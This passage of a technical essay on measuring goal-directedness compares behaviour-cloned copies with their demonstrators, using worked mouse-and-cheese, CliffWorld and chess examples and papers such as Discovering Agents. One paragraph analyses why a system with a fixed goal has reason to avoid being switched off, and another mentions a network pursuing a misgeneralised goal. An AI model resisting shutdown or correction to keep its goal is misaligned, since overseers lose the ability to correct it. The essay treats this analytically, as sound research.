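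Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider sensible is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. A sensible account of a person has to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating desires from mistakes.

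These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is also complicated, and they don't show that another program could produce the same behaviour in fewer bits. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour works through desires and biases, the degenerate pairs are built from that program and are slightly longer. The same could be true of the straight run to the balloon, where one short goal generates many moves.

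A simplicity prior can eliminate goals that list a system's behaviour move by move, because the list grows with the record while a real goal stays the same length. It is much less effective against a degenerate pair that uses the short goal to generate the behaviour and then relabels it, because such a pair is longer by only a fixed number of bits. The sensible pair's advantage therefore doesn't grow as the observer collects more data. The size of that advantage depends on the programming language, and which languages count as reasonable is an open question.

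The choice between compatible pairs does not affect predictions of what a mouse will do next. It does matter to someone who wants to help the mouse and needs to know whether to bring it cheese or company. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to the case where every reward function remains possible. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

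Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must use shared assumptions about goals and rationality, called normative assumptions, that they didn't learn from observation. Both scores contain such assumptions. MEG is limited to soft-optimal planners and the agents-versus-devices test to ε-greedy ones, so neither allows a planner that ignores its goal. These limits don't determine the goal, because by the second half of the theorem, if a planner can produce a policy at all, some reward function will make it do so. For a soft-optimal planner, rewarding the system for its own actions is enough. The observer still has to decide which utility functions to allow, and if "match the demonstrator" is one of them, a live copier can get a high score for copying.

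## What score does an imperfect or blended copy get?

An imperfect copy can score lower than its demonstrator, about the same, or higher. Its score depends less on how many mistakes it makes than on how much they set it back and what situations they put it in. A copy can look more goal-directed than its demonstrator if it makes fewer random mistakes. A copy trained on several demonstrators can fail to pursue a goal they all pursued.

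### One decision

If a program trained on runs of the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 learns a probability of 0.75 instead, its MEG is 0.13 nats, compared with 0.19 for the mouse. A program that copies a perfect mouse but learns 0.99 scores 0.64 nats instead of 0.69. The table gives these and three other examples, along with the extra cloning loss, which is the divergence of the copy from its demonstrator.

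| Demonstrator's probability of "towards the cheese" | Copy's probability | Extra cloning loss (nats) | Demonstrator's MEG | Copy's MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.0003 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.009 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 0.685 |

In every row, the score changes by more than the loss does. For the 0.8 mouse, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the probability, while the gap in score grows roughly in proportion to the error. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 divides the extra loss by about 23 but the gap by less than 5. A copy of a perfect mouse that fails with a small probability δ has an extra loss of about δ, and its score falls by about δ(1 + ln(1/δ)). A loss within 0.01 nats of the minimum therefore doesn't guarantee that the copy's score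 is equally close to the demonstrator's.

A rule of thumb applies to both mice. If a copy's expected utility is lower than its demonstrator's by a small amount *d*, its score is lower by about β*d*, where β is the rationality parameter of the best model of the demonstrator. The copy at 0.75 has an expected utility of 0.5, and the mouse has 0.6. With β at ln 2, the rule gives a fall of 0.07 nats, and the actual fall is 0.06. Better demonstrators have a higher β, so the same shortfall lowers their copies' scores more.

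Copies trained on very few recordings tend to score higher than their demonstrator, for the same reason that estimates of MEG from a few runs tend to be too high. A program cloned from ten runs of the 0.8 mouse learns whatever success rate those runs happen to have, and the scores of such programs average 0.25. Each score is accurate for the program itself, because the program has the policy that its sample suggests.

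Such small differences barely change the result of the agents-versus-devices test. If a perfect mouse makes ten runs, five with the cheese on each side, the test assigns a probability of 0.77 that it is an agent. The copy at 0.99 produces an identical record nine times out of ten, and its average probability is 0.75.

### When one situation decides the score

In a longer task, a copy can match its demonstrator in all situations but one and still lose nearly all of its score. For example, suppose a mouse makes ten decisions with four possible actions each. The first is a choice of four doors. One door leads into a maze, where only one sequence of nine moves reaches the cheese. The other three lead into separate empty yards, where the mouse still makes nine moves but none of them affects anything.

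The demonstrator enters the maze and follows the one successful route, so it scores 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 nats. The copy has the same policy everywhere except at the doors, where it always chooses the same yard, so it would solve the maze if it went in. For the goal of getting the cheese, its MEG is about a millionth of a nat, since a random mouse almost never gets the cheese either. If the observer uses the mouse's final location as the target variable and looks for a better goal, "reach that yard" raises the score to ln 4, or 1.4 nats. No goal based on final location can score higher, because nine of the copy's ten moves don't affect where it ends up.

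MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, for example if they take different actions in the start state and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. This happens because MEG covers only the situations that a system reaches.

"Almost identical" here means that the policies agree in nearly every possible situation. By the standard of cloning, the two mice are far apart, because the copy gives the demonstrator's first move a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. A copy that chose the maze 99 percent of the time and then followed the route would have an extra loss of 0.01 nats and a score of 13.7.

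A small loss over the whole run is therefore more reassuring than agreement in most situations, but it doesn't limit the gap in nats. When 1 percent of runs fail at the first door, the copy loses about 1 percent of what all the later moves would have contributed, on top of a small fixed amount. The cloning loss is 0.01 whatever the number of decisions, but the gap grows from 0.2 nats with ten decisions to 1.4 with a hundred and 14 with a thousand. The demonstrator's score also grows with the length of the task, so the gap stays close to 1 percent of that score.

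### Costly mistakes

Even that share can be large if a rare mistake is heavily penalized. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a windy grid where such mistakes are possible. In one experiment they scored ε-greedy policies, which head for the goal but make random errors at a rate set by ε. These policies resemble a copy that has learned the right moves but sometimes slips, though they weren't trained copies themselves.

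| Error rate ε | MEG for the actual reward | MEG when the search covers all utilities over squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

The 2.4 in the first row is 94 percent lower than the 37.8 that the optimal policy scored for the one-square goal. But the 37.8 comes from a separate experiment, and the paper refers readers to its code for the settings. The drop can be attributed to errors at a rate of 0.1 only if the code shows that both experiments used the same run length and reward. The two columns of the table can be compared directly, and they differ by a factor of 11 even at the lowest error rate.

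The actual reward scores so badly because a soft-optimal model makes harmful errors less often than mild ones, while the copy makes both equally often. Suppose a square allows three moves, with forward worth 1, back worth 0, and stepping off the cliff worth −10. A copy that goes forward 90 percent of the time and makes each of the other moves 5 percent of the time has an expected utility of only 0.4. A soft-optimal system with the same expected utility would step back 41 percent of the time and go off the cliff only 1.7 percent of the time. Nearly all of its mistakes would be steps back, whereas half of the copy's mistakes are steps off the cliff, so the copy's MEG is 0.34. If the cliff were as harmless as stepping back, a soft-optimal model would fit the copy exactly, and the same behaviour would score 0.70.

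A search over all utility functions can drop the cliff penalty in the same way, which probably explains why the second column of the table is much higher.

The first column falls almost to zero at an error rate of 0.6, but the second is still at 1.0, so the policy isn't yet random. For a known reward, a score of zero means only that a policy earns what a random policy would. A policy that walks clumsily beside a cliff may earn that little while still clearly heading somewhere.

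If a mistake is bad enough, the copy can score far below the demonstrator even when it rarely makes that mistake. Suppose stepping off the cliff is worth −1,000. A demonstrator that always goes forward scores ln 3, or 1.10. A copy that steps off once in a thousand times and otherwise goes forward scores 0.40, although its extra loss is only 0.001 nats. So a low cloning loss doesn't guarantee a similar score, even for a single decision, unless the observer also limits how bad the outcomes can be.

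The agents in the agents-versus-devices test are themselves ε-greedy, so the test would predict the copy that goes forward 90 percent of the time equally well whether the penalty for the cliff is zero or a thousand.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Real cloning errors are unlikely to be uniform. A copy learns from the situations its demonstrator reached, so one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another. Engineers have seen this in self-driving cars, which can drift slowly off the road.

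Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the standard analysis to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. Under that analysis, the copy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a constant times *R* × *H* × (error rate per step), where *H* is the number of steps and *R* is the largest possible total reward. If every step can earn up to 1, *R* equals *H*, and the shortfall can grow with the square of *H*. Ross and Bagnell showed that a shortfall this large can occur in an environment with only three states.

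For example, suppose a copy makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, and each step earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake and nothing afterwards. On average, the copy loses a reward of about 0.5 in a run of ten steps and 37 in a run of a hundred, so making the run ten times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large.

An imperfect copy's MEG depends on whether it can recover from a mistake. Suppose a run has 100 decisions, each with four actions of which one is right. A demonstrator that is always right scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats. If the decisions are independent and the utility counts how many are right, a copy with a 1 percent error rate per decision scores 131.9. If a single mistake forfeits all the utility, a copy with the same error rate completes only 37 percent of its runs and scores 50.1. The extra cloning loss is 1.0 nat per run in both tasks.

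Foster and colleagues found that the quadratic growth is often avoidable. They assume that the learner could adopt the demonstrator's exact policy and that it trains with the logarithmic loss, as in the cloning described earlier. Minimising this loss over whole runs fits the probabilities of entire trajectories, and the quality of the fit depends on the number of runs the learner has seen, not their length. The copy and the demonstrator pass through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same along the copy's runs as along the demonstrator's, so a good fit on the recordings carries over to what the copy does alone.

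For a demonstrator that never acts at random, their result limits the shortfall to

8*R* ln(2*N*/δ) / *n*,

where *N* is the number of policies the learner chooses from, *n* is the number of recorded runs and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and δ at 0.05, the copy falls short by at most 0.85 percent of *R*. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. It can still matter indirectly, because *R* may grow with it, and so may *N* if the learner uses a separate rule for each step.

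The team tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Copies didn't fall further behind their demonstrators as the runs got longer, and in the game they did slightly better. Demonstrators that act at random, like the 0.8 mouse, are harder to copy. For them, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many recordings instead of ten times as many.

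In an MDP, the MEG for a known utility depends on the policy only through its expected utility. A bound on the shortfall in reward therefore also limits how far the score can fall, though that limit may be loose. In the task where one mistake forfeits everything, a shortfall of 0.85 percent would still lower the score of 138.6 nats by about 1.2 nats.

The assumption that the learner could adopt the demonstrator's policy often fails. A program without memory can't copy a mouse that turns away from the cheese on every fifth run, and a small network may be unable to represent a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the error then grows with the length of the run again. In one of their cases, a policy available to the learner closely matches the demonstrator over whole runs, but cloning picks a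 different one, whose error grows in proportion to the run's length until it reaches the maximum.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this in general. Another way of fitting the data avoids it but is impractical to compute. An observer scoring goal-directedness may therefore see a copy do much worse than its demonstrator even though the same class of policies contains a better one, and more recordings wouldn't necessarily help.

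Copying is harder when actions are continuous, as with a robot arm that can apply any amount of force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a lower bound on the error that includes a factor growing by 5 percent with every step, up to a cap. Without the cap, this factor would reach about 119 over 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes this work as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure can't prevent exponential growth in error. It adds that compounding errors appear more benign in tasks with a fixed list of actions. The mouse and the grids are tasks of this kind, so their scores may give too favourable a picture of copies that control a body.

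Chess programs show the same drift. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a network trained to imitate a program that searches ahead. The network itself does not search, so it plays worse and reaches different positions from those in its training games. MEG would average each player's score over the positions that player reaches, so the two scores could differ both because the network makes worse moves and because it plays from worse positions.

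### Copies of several demonstrators

Blending can cause a different kind of error, even when the training fits the recordings perfectly. For example, one mouse might always go to the cheese while another in the same corridor always avoids it. Each has a MEG of 0.69, because a utility function and its opposite give the same score. If a program trains on both sets of runs without labels showing which mouse made which, half of the turns in its data go towards the cheese. Cloning then gives a 0.5 probability of turning towards the cheese, and the program scores zero for every utility function.

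*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this result. If every expert faces the same situations equally often, a learner that fits the pooled data perfectly learns the average of the experts' action probabilities. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best expert's.

Relative to its demonstrators, a blend usually does worse on MEG than on reward. MEG scores each demonstrator using the model that predicts it best, but it uses a single model for the whole blend. A blend's score therefore can't exceed the average of its demonstrators' scores and is usually lower. For example, blending the 0.8 mouse with a perfect mouse gives a copy that goes to the cheese with probability 0.9. The copy scores 0.37, while its demonstrators average 0.44.

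A program that can see its own earlier turns can do better than choosing at random on every turn. Suppose each recorded run consists of ten turns by one mouse, with the cheese in a new place each time. The program can learn that all ten go the same way. It chooses at random on the first turn and then sticks with that choice, so it imitates one mouse for the whole run.

Over many runs, this program still gets the cheese half the time, so its MEG for getting the cheese is zero. But if the ten results are the target variables and the models can also use the earlier turns, a utility function that rewards getting the same result every time predicts nine of the ten turns with certainty. The program then scores 9 × ln 2, or 6.2 nats, compared with 6.9 for each mouse over ten turns. It scores ln 2 less because the models can't predict which mouse it will imitate next.

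The agents-versus-devices test avoids this difficulty because it scores one record at a time. If the program sticks to one goal throughout a ten-turn run, the probability of "agent" is 0.77 whichever mouse it imitates, the same as for either demonstrator. The program that flips a coin on every turn averages 0.51. The switching prior wouldn't fix this low score, because the observer would have to assume a change of goal on about half of the turns, and each change would carry a penalty.

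An engineer can also give the program the demonstrator's name as an input. If the name is always that of the cheese-seeking mouse, the program is an exact copy of that mouse and scores 0.69 for getting the cheese. If the two names come up equally often, it again scores zero for getting the cheese. Its score rises to 0.69 if the observer makes the name a target variable, so that "do what the named mouse would do" becomes a possible goal.

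Chess researchers have built copies of this more specific kind. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) models individual players instead of the whole population, and learns a new player's habits from a small number of past games. It also describes systems that can identify players from their moves. This suggests that a copy with a memory may be able to settle into one player's style without being told the player's name.

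A blended copy can score higher than any of its demonstrators if each one is recorded mostly in the situations it handles well. Suppose one mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left but guesses when it is on the right, and another does the reverse. Each succeeds 75 percent of the time and scores 0.13. If the recordings contain equal numbers of both mice on both sides, the copy also scores 0.13. But if 90 percent of the recordings for each side come from the mouse that always finds the cheese there, the copy succeeds 95 percent of the time and scores 0.49.

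Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Their example is lawyers, who comment on questions of law more often than other people do. They prove that a copy of two experts can outperform both in this way only if each expert tends to appear more often in the situations it handles better. The scores of the two mice don't limit the copy here, because the observer calculated them over the whole corridor, while the recordings mostly show each mouse on the side it handles better.

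### Copies that outscore their source

A copy can outscore its demonstrator even when it has only one. For example, a program can learn the 0.8 mouse's action probabilities exactly but always take the most likely action instead of choosing at random according to those probabilities. That action is always to go towards the cheese, so the program never misses. Its MEG is 0.69, more than three times the mouse's 0.19. The probability of "agent" is 0.77 given the program's record of ten runs, compared with an average of 0.58 for the mouse's records.

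A setting called the **temperature**, τ, covers the range between these two ways of choosing. The usual method raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the program behaves as the mouse did. At 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the cheese become 16 to 1, and MEG rises to 0.47. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the program chooses the likeliest action approaches 1. For a single decision by a soft-optimal policy, the temperature divides β, so lowering the temperature models a system with the same goal that makes fewer mistakes.

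Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any single expert that usually acts optimally but sometimes picks an action completely at random. They also tested it on chess by training networks to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess, which supplied about a billion games. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. None of them was given the players' ratings, any reward for winning, or the board position.

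At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, above every player in their training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players vary their moves less, so there are fewer scattered mistakes to remove. Moves in common positions did vary less in the data with higher rating limits.

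They also looked at where the improvement came from, using the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also chose a strong chess engine's preferred move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a key moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in the pooled data is often a sound one.

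The experiment didn't measure goal-directedness, but the direction of the effect follows from the definition of MEG. Against a fixed opponent, the score for winning depends only on a player's expected result. If the ratings are right, two of these networks would score higher for winning than any of the people they copied. The same networks would score lower at a temperature of 1, so anyone comparing a copy with its demonstrator needs to state the temperature.

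In a later experiment, Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who wrote short passages about fictional people and places. Each expert had correct beliefs about some facts and random errors about the rest. A language model trained on 100 experts, each of whom knew 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts.

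Randomness also limits how well prediction accuracy can measure the quality of a copy. *Chessformer* (2026), whose network design *Beyond Search-Imitation* builds on, reports that accuracy in predicting weak players' moves levels off at around 50 percent. Larger networks help little, because weak play is easy to model but inconsistent. An exact copy of a weak player would match the player's moves even less often, since it would make its own random choices. A program that always played the player's most likely move would match more often, but could have a quite different MEG.

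A copy that always takes its demonstrator's most likely action avoids only the mistakes that the demonstrator makes less often than it acts correctly. Suppose a mouse always turns left when the cheese is on the left, but also turns left six times out of ten when the cheese is on the right. It gets the cheese 70 percent of the time overall and scores 0.08. Its copy turns left every time, so it gets the cheese on half of its runs, as a random mouse would, and its score for getting the cheese is zero.

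## What happens when the world or the demonstrator changes?

A mouse and an exact copy of it get the same MEG because they act alike in every situation they reach. They might still act differently if someone moved the cheese. A mouse that noticed the move would go somewhere else, but a copy trained on old recordings might keep turning the old way. On one definition of agency, only a system that would adapt to such a change is an agent.

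### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The definition excludes the rock that happens to fit a pipe, because the rock would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues use the rock as an objection to the agents-versus-devices test. They also object that the test can't work when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no description of the choice is much shorter than the choice itself. The test's formulas confirm this, since the goal and the device each give the choice a probability of 1/2, so the probability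 of "agent" stays at 1/2 whatever the system chose.

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal model to find out whether something adapts. The ordinary variables describe a single run, such as where the mouse went. Each also has a **mechanism variable**, which describes the rule behind it. The mouse's policy and the chance that the cheese is on the right are both mechanisms. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed apart from the mouse's policy, and checks whether the policy changes. They then repeat the experiment with the mouse's movements disconnected from their effects. If the policy no longer responds, the mouse was adapting because of what its movements could achieve.

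A similar experiment distinguishes ends from means. Suppose a mouse changes its policy when the floor gets more slippery. If it stops doing so when an experimenter makes its position irrelevant to getting the cheese, then its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after every change, which a mouse may well fail to do.

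### A mouse on ice

Their main example has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle. It goes left or right without knowing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that goes right can get it either by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when it isn't:

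0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left gives only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. A good planner therefore always goes right, and a program cloned from recordings of it learns to do the same. In this world, both have a MEG of 0.69 for that goal.

The experimenter now lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. A planner that knows about the change goes left and keeps its 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. The frozen copy still goes right, and its chance falls to 0.30. Kenton and colleagues describe this change but don't score a copy, so the scores that follow are worked examples.

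Scores from the new world alone mostly fail to distinguish the copy from the planner. The copy now always makes the worse choice, but it still scores 0.69, the same as the planner, because MEG treats a utility function and its opposite alike. The signed variant gives the copy −0.69. The agents-versus-devices test can't separate the two systems either. After ten runs in the new world, each has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being an agent, because a device can learn "always go left" or "always go right" as easily as an agent can learn its error rate.

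The difference appears when the observer fits one model to both worlds. A system whose goal is cheese should choose well in both, so the observer uses a single β. With one choice in each world, the planner scores 2 × ln 2, or 1.39 nats. The copy makes the better choice in one world and the worse choice in the other. Any nonzero β loses more accuracy in one world than it gains in the other, so the best β is zero and the copy scores 0.

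The agents-versus-devices test also distinguishes the planner from the copy if the observer combines ten runs from each world into one record. The hypothesis "it wants the cheese" predicts all twenty of the planner's turns. A device whose turns can't depend on the world doesn't predict them well, because the record has ten turns each way, in no order that such a device can use. The odds are 184,756 to 1 in favour of "agent" for the planner, and 184,756 to 1 in favour of "device" for the copy. If a device's turns can depend on the world, the planner's odds drop to about 6 to 1, because "right in the old world, left in the new one" is then an easy rule to learn.

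The gap between the MEG scores depends on how often the observer tests each world. If one test in ten takes place in the new world, the copy makes the better choice nine times out of ten and scores 0.37 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for the planner.

The planner must also know about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting the mouse learn from repeated runs. On the first run after the change, a real mouse would presumably go right, like the copy. Even a mouse that began by thinking the two worlds equally likely might learn slowly. If it learned only whether it got the cheese on each run, it would need ten runs on average before it considered the new world at least 20 times as likely as the old one. An experimenter who stopped after a few runs could miss the difference between the mouse and its copy.

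### Changing what the actions do

Across the two worlds, the copy scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. It scores 1.39 for the goal of being in the right-hand square, because it makes the better choice for that goal in both worlds. Perhaps the copy is a capable agent with the wrong goal, like Langosco and colleagues' network, which kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese.

To rule this out, the experimenter has to change how the actions work as well as where the cheese is. Suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side three times in four. A mouse that wants to be on the right should now set off to the left. The table gives each system's choice and its chance of getting the cheese.

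| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of slipping | Planner that wants cheese | Planner that wants the right-hand square | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | Right, 0.70 | Right, 0.70 | Right, 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | Left, 0.70 | Right, 0.30 | Right, 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | Left, 0.70 | Left, 0.70 | Right, 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | Right, 0.70 | Left, 0.30 | Right, 0.70 |

With one choice in each of the four worlds and a single β, the planner whose goal is cheese scores 2.77 for cheese and zero for the right-hand square, and the planner whose goal is the square scores the reverse. The frozen copy scores zero for both goals, and for every other utility function over where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese. This is because the worse ice swaps the consequences of the two choices, so a goal that favoured going right before must favour going left afterwards.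 The only goal that still fits the copy is "go right", a utility over its own action, and that kind of goal fits any deterministic system.

In the last row, the two changes cancel out, so the copy gets the cheese 70 percent of the time again. An observer who tested it only in that world might wrongly think it had adapted.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under changes like these may distinguish its "true" goals, which would still predict its behaviour in new conditions, from spurious ones, which predict it only in the conditions already observed. They leave this extension of MEG to future work, so fitting one β to several worlds is only one possible way to do it.

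### What counts as a change in the world?

MacDermott and Everitt helped write *Discovering Agents*, but in the paper that introduced MEG, MacDermott and colleagues object that its definition doesn't settle which variables are mechanisms. Someone can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings.

Whether a frozen copy counts as adapting depends on how the observer describes the change. The mouse in the corridor smells which end the cheese is at and usually goes there, and so does its frozen copy. If the observer treats the position of the cheese as an ordinary input, the copy has one fixed policy and never adapts. But the observer could also treat each new position as a new rule about which turn leads to cheese, and then the same program adapts every time someone moves the cheese. The copy on the ice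 failed so clearly because it could sense nothing that indicated where the cheese was likely to be.

Kenton and colleagues concede that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. If an observer leaves out the real utility variable, the procedure labels whatever directly affects it as a utility instead. MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer where a matter of degree would fit better, and that it is hard to apply in practice. Measuring a mechanism exactly would take an infinite number of runs. But they say MEG's main drawback is that its results may not hold outside the conditions in which the observer measured them.

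The objection about mechanisms is a good argument against using adaptation to separate agents sharply from other systems, but it is much weaker against using changes as tests. An observer can list the changes, state who knew about them and report what happened, just as they already have to state the target variables. For example, the copy's chance of getting the cheese falls from 0.70 to 0.30 regardless of what counts as a mechanism.

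### Frozen policies and the training behind them

The copy failed on the ice because it was no longer being trained, and being a copy had little to do with it. A network rewarded for reaching the cheese would also have learned to go right in the original grid, and without further training it would have kept going right after the change.

Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. By their definition, the policy that reinforcement learning produces is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, they don't count a thermostat alone as an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the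 process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The definition therefore separates the mouse from its frozen copy, but it groups the copy with most systems trained by reward. A network with fixed settings can still have a policy that adapts. It can turn a different way if its inputs show that the cheese has moved, or if it has a memory of its last few runs.

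The difference between copying and learning from reward matters more when training continues after the change. A program that learns from reward will now get little reward for going right, and it will switch to going left once it has tried that often enough. A program that learns by cloning receives no reward, so it changes only if the demonstrator does. The table shows what each would eventually learn in the icy grid, starting from "always go right".

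| What the experimenter does | Continued training on reward | Continued training on new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the cheese and tells the demonstrator | Goes left | Goes left |
| Moves the cheese and keeps it secret from the demonstrator | Goes left | Goes right |
| Leaves the cheese alone but bribes the demonstrator to go left | Goes right | Goes left |

In the first row, both programs seem to follow the cheese. The other two rows show that the cloning program adapts to the cheese only through the demonstrator.

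Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement inside a single learning system. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose an action. If someone changes how the actions affect the world, the critic revises its estimates, and the actor's policy changes only if those estimates do. The procedure therefore identifies two agents, a critic that tries to estimate the reward accurately and an actor that tries to choose actions the critic rates highly.

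By the same reasoning, a cloning program and its continuing training would together count as an agent whose goal is to match the demonstrator. If an engineer reversed the training signal so that every match counted as an error, the program would learn to avoid matching the demonstrator.

The demonstrator and the program, taken together, may still be directed at cheese. Kenton and colleagues warn that one plausible diagram of the actor-critic system would suggest that it isn't trying to influence its reward, although in any practical sense it is. A coarser diagram that treats the actor and the critic as one agent gives the expected answer. An observer could draw the cloning arrangement just as coarsely by leaving out the demonstrator. They would then see a program that goes right while the cheese is usually on the right and left once it is usually on the left, and they would call it a cheese-seeker.

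Cloning can also be slow to adapt. Suppose the engineer adds 100 new recordings, all going left, to 1,000 old ones that all go right. The program then goes left only 9 percent of the time, and its chance of getting the cheese rises from 0.30 to 0.34. With as many new recordings as old ones, the chance would reach 0.50. To get back to 0.70, the engineer would have to discard the old recordings or give the program a way to tell which world it is in.

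### When the demonstrator wants something else

According to the note to the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, borrowed goal-directedness doesn't count. Changing the demonstrator's goal shows why this view is appealing. Suppose a robot assistant is helping its owner find cheese. The owner then decides they would rather have water, and the assistant starts looking for water too. It now seems that the assistant was only ever trying to get whatever its owner wanted.

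The distinction could affect whether a system allows itself to be switched off. A system with a fixed goal of its own has a reason to avoid it, since it can't get the cheese afterwards. An assistant that is unsure what its owner wants has some reason to allow it, because the owner's decision is evidence about what they want. An owner and an imitator may also diverge as they become more capable, because the owner gets better at reaching their own goals while the imitator is only supposed to get better at imitating the owner as they are.

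However, this argument is about an assistant that is still learning from its owner. A program trained on recordings from when the owner wanted cheese, and then frozen, would keep looking for cheese after the owner changed their mind. Suppose a corridor has cheese at one end and water at the other. The owner, the assistant and the frozen program can all smell both, and each makes one choice before the change of mind and one after it.

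| System | Joint MEG for "get the cheese" | Joint MEG for "get what the owner wants now" |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | 0 | 1.39 |
| Assistant that is still learning | 0 | 1.39 |
| Copy frozen before the change of mind | 1.39 | 0 |

The frozen copy looks like a more single-minded cheese-seeker than the owner it learned from. If the intuition behind the essay's note is right, it applies to the ongoing arrangement between owner and learner, and much less clearly to a finished copy. But if the recordings include several changes of mind, a copy might learn what prompts them, for example that the owner prefers water on hot days, and change its behaviour at the same moments. That copy would be following something closer to the owner's deeper preferences.

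Unfamiliar mazes give another reason to think that a copy can be as goal-directed as its demonstrator. To predict what a cheese-seeker would do in one, a copy seemingly has to work out where the cheese is and how to get there, as the cheese-seeker does. A copy that can't do this is more like a tool than an agent, but if it can, it is hard to see why it should matter that it learned by copying.

A reader's comment under a post by the online writer gwern takes a middle position, arguing that a model trained to fit recorded data is less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcing its own outputs, because fitting the data mostly means covering all the possibilities. The commenter adds that the model must still simulate a goal-directed agent to fit the data well. This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but the part about covering possibilities fits the earlier examples in which blending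 demonstrators lowered a copy's MEG.

### What a copy must know in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a result close to the claim that a copy needs what its demonstrator has. They consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must choose well immediately, without retraining. Its **regret** is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret is low for a large enough set of changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The reconstruction is exact when the regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

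An agent's choices can reveal its model of the world. Suppose a mouse picks one end of a corridor and gets the cheese if it is there. An observer doesn't know the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right, but suspects that the mouse does. The observer tells the mouse that someone will put the cheese on the left with probability *m* and otherwise leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − *m*)*q*, so a mouse that always picks the likelier end switches from right to left when this falls below one half. If it switches when *m* reaches 4/9, *q* must be 0.9.

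If the mouse's choices can fall up to 0.05 short of the best expected utility, the switch shows only that *q* is between 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt use a similar method in their proof. They look for mixtures of changes at which the agent's choice switches, and use them to recover the causal relations among all the variables that affect the agent's utility, including some the agent never observes.

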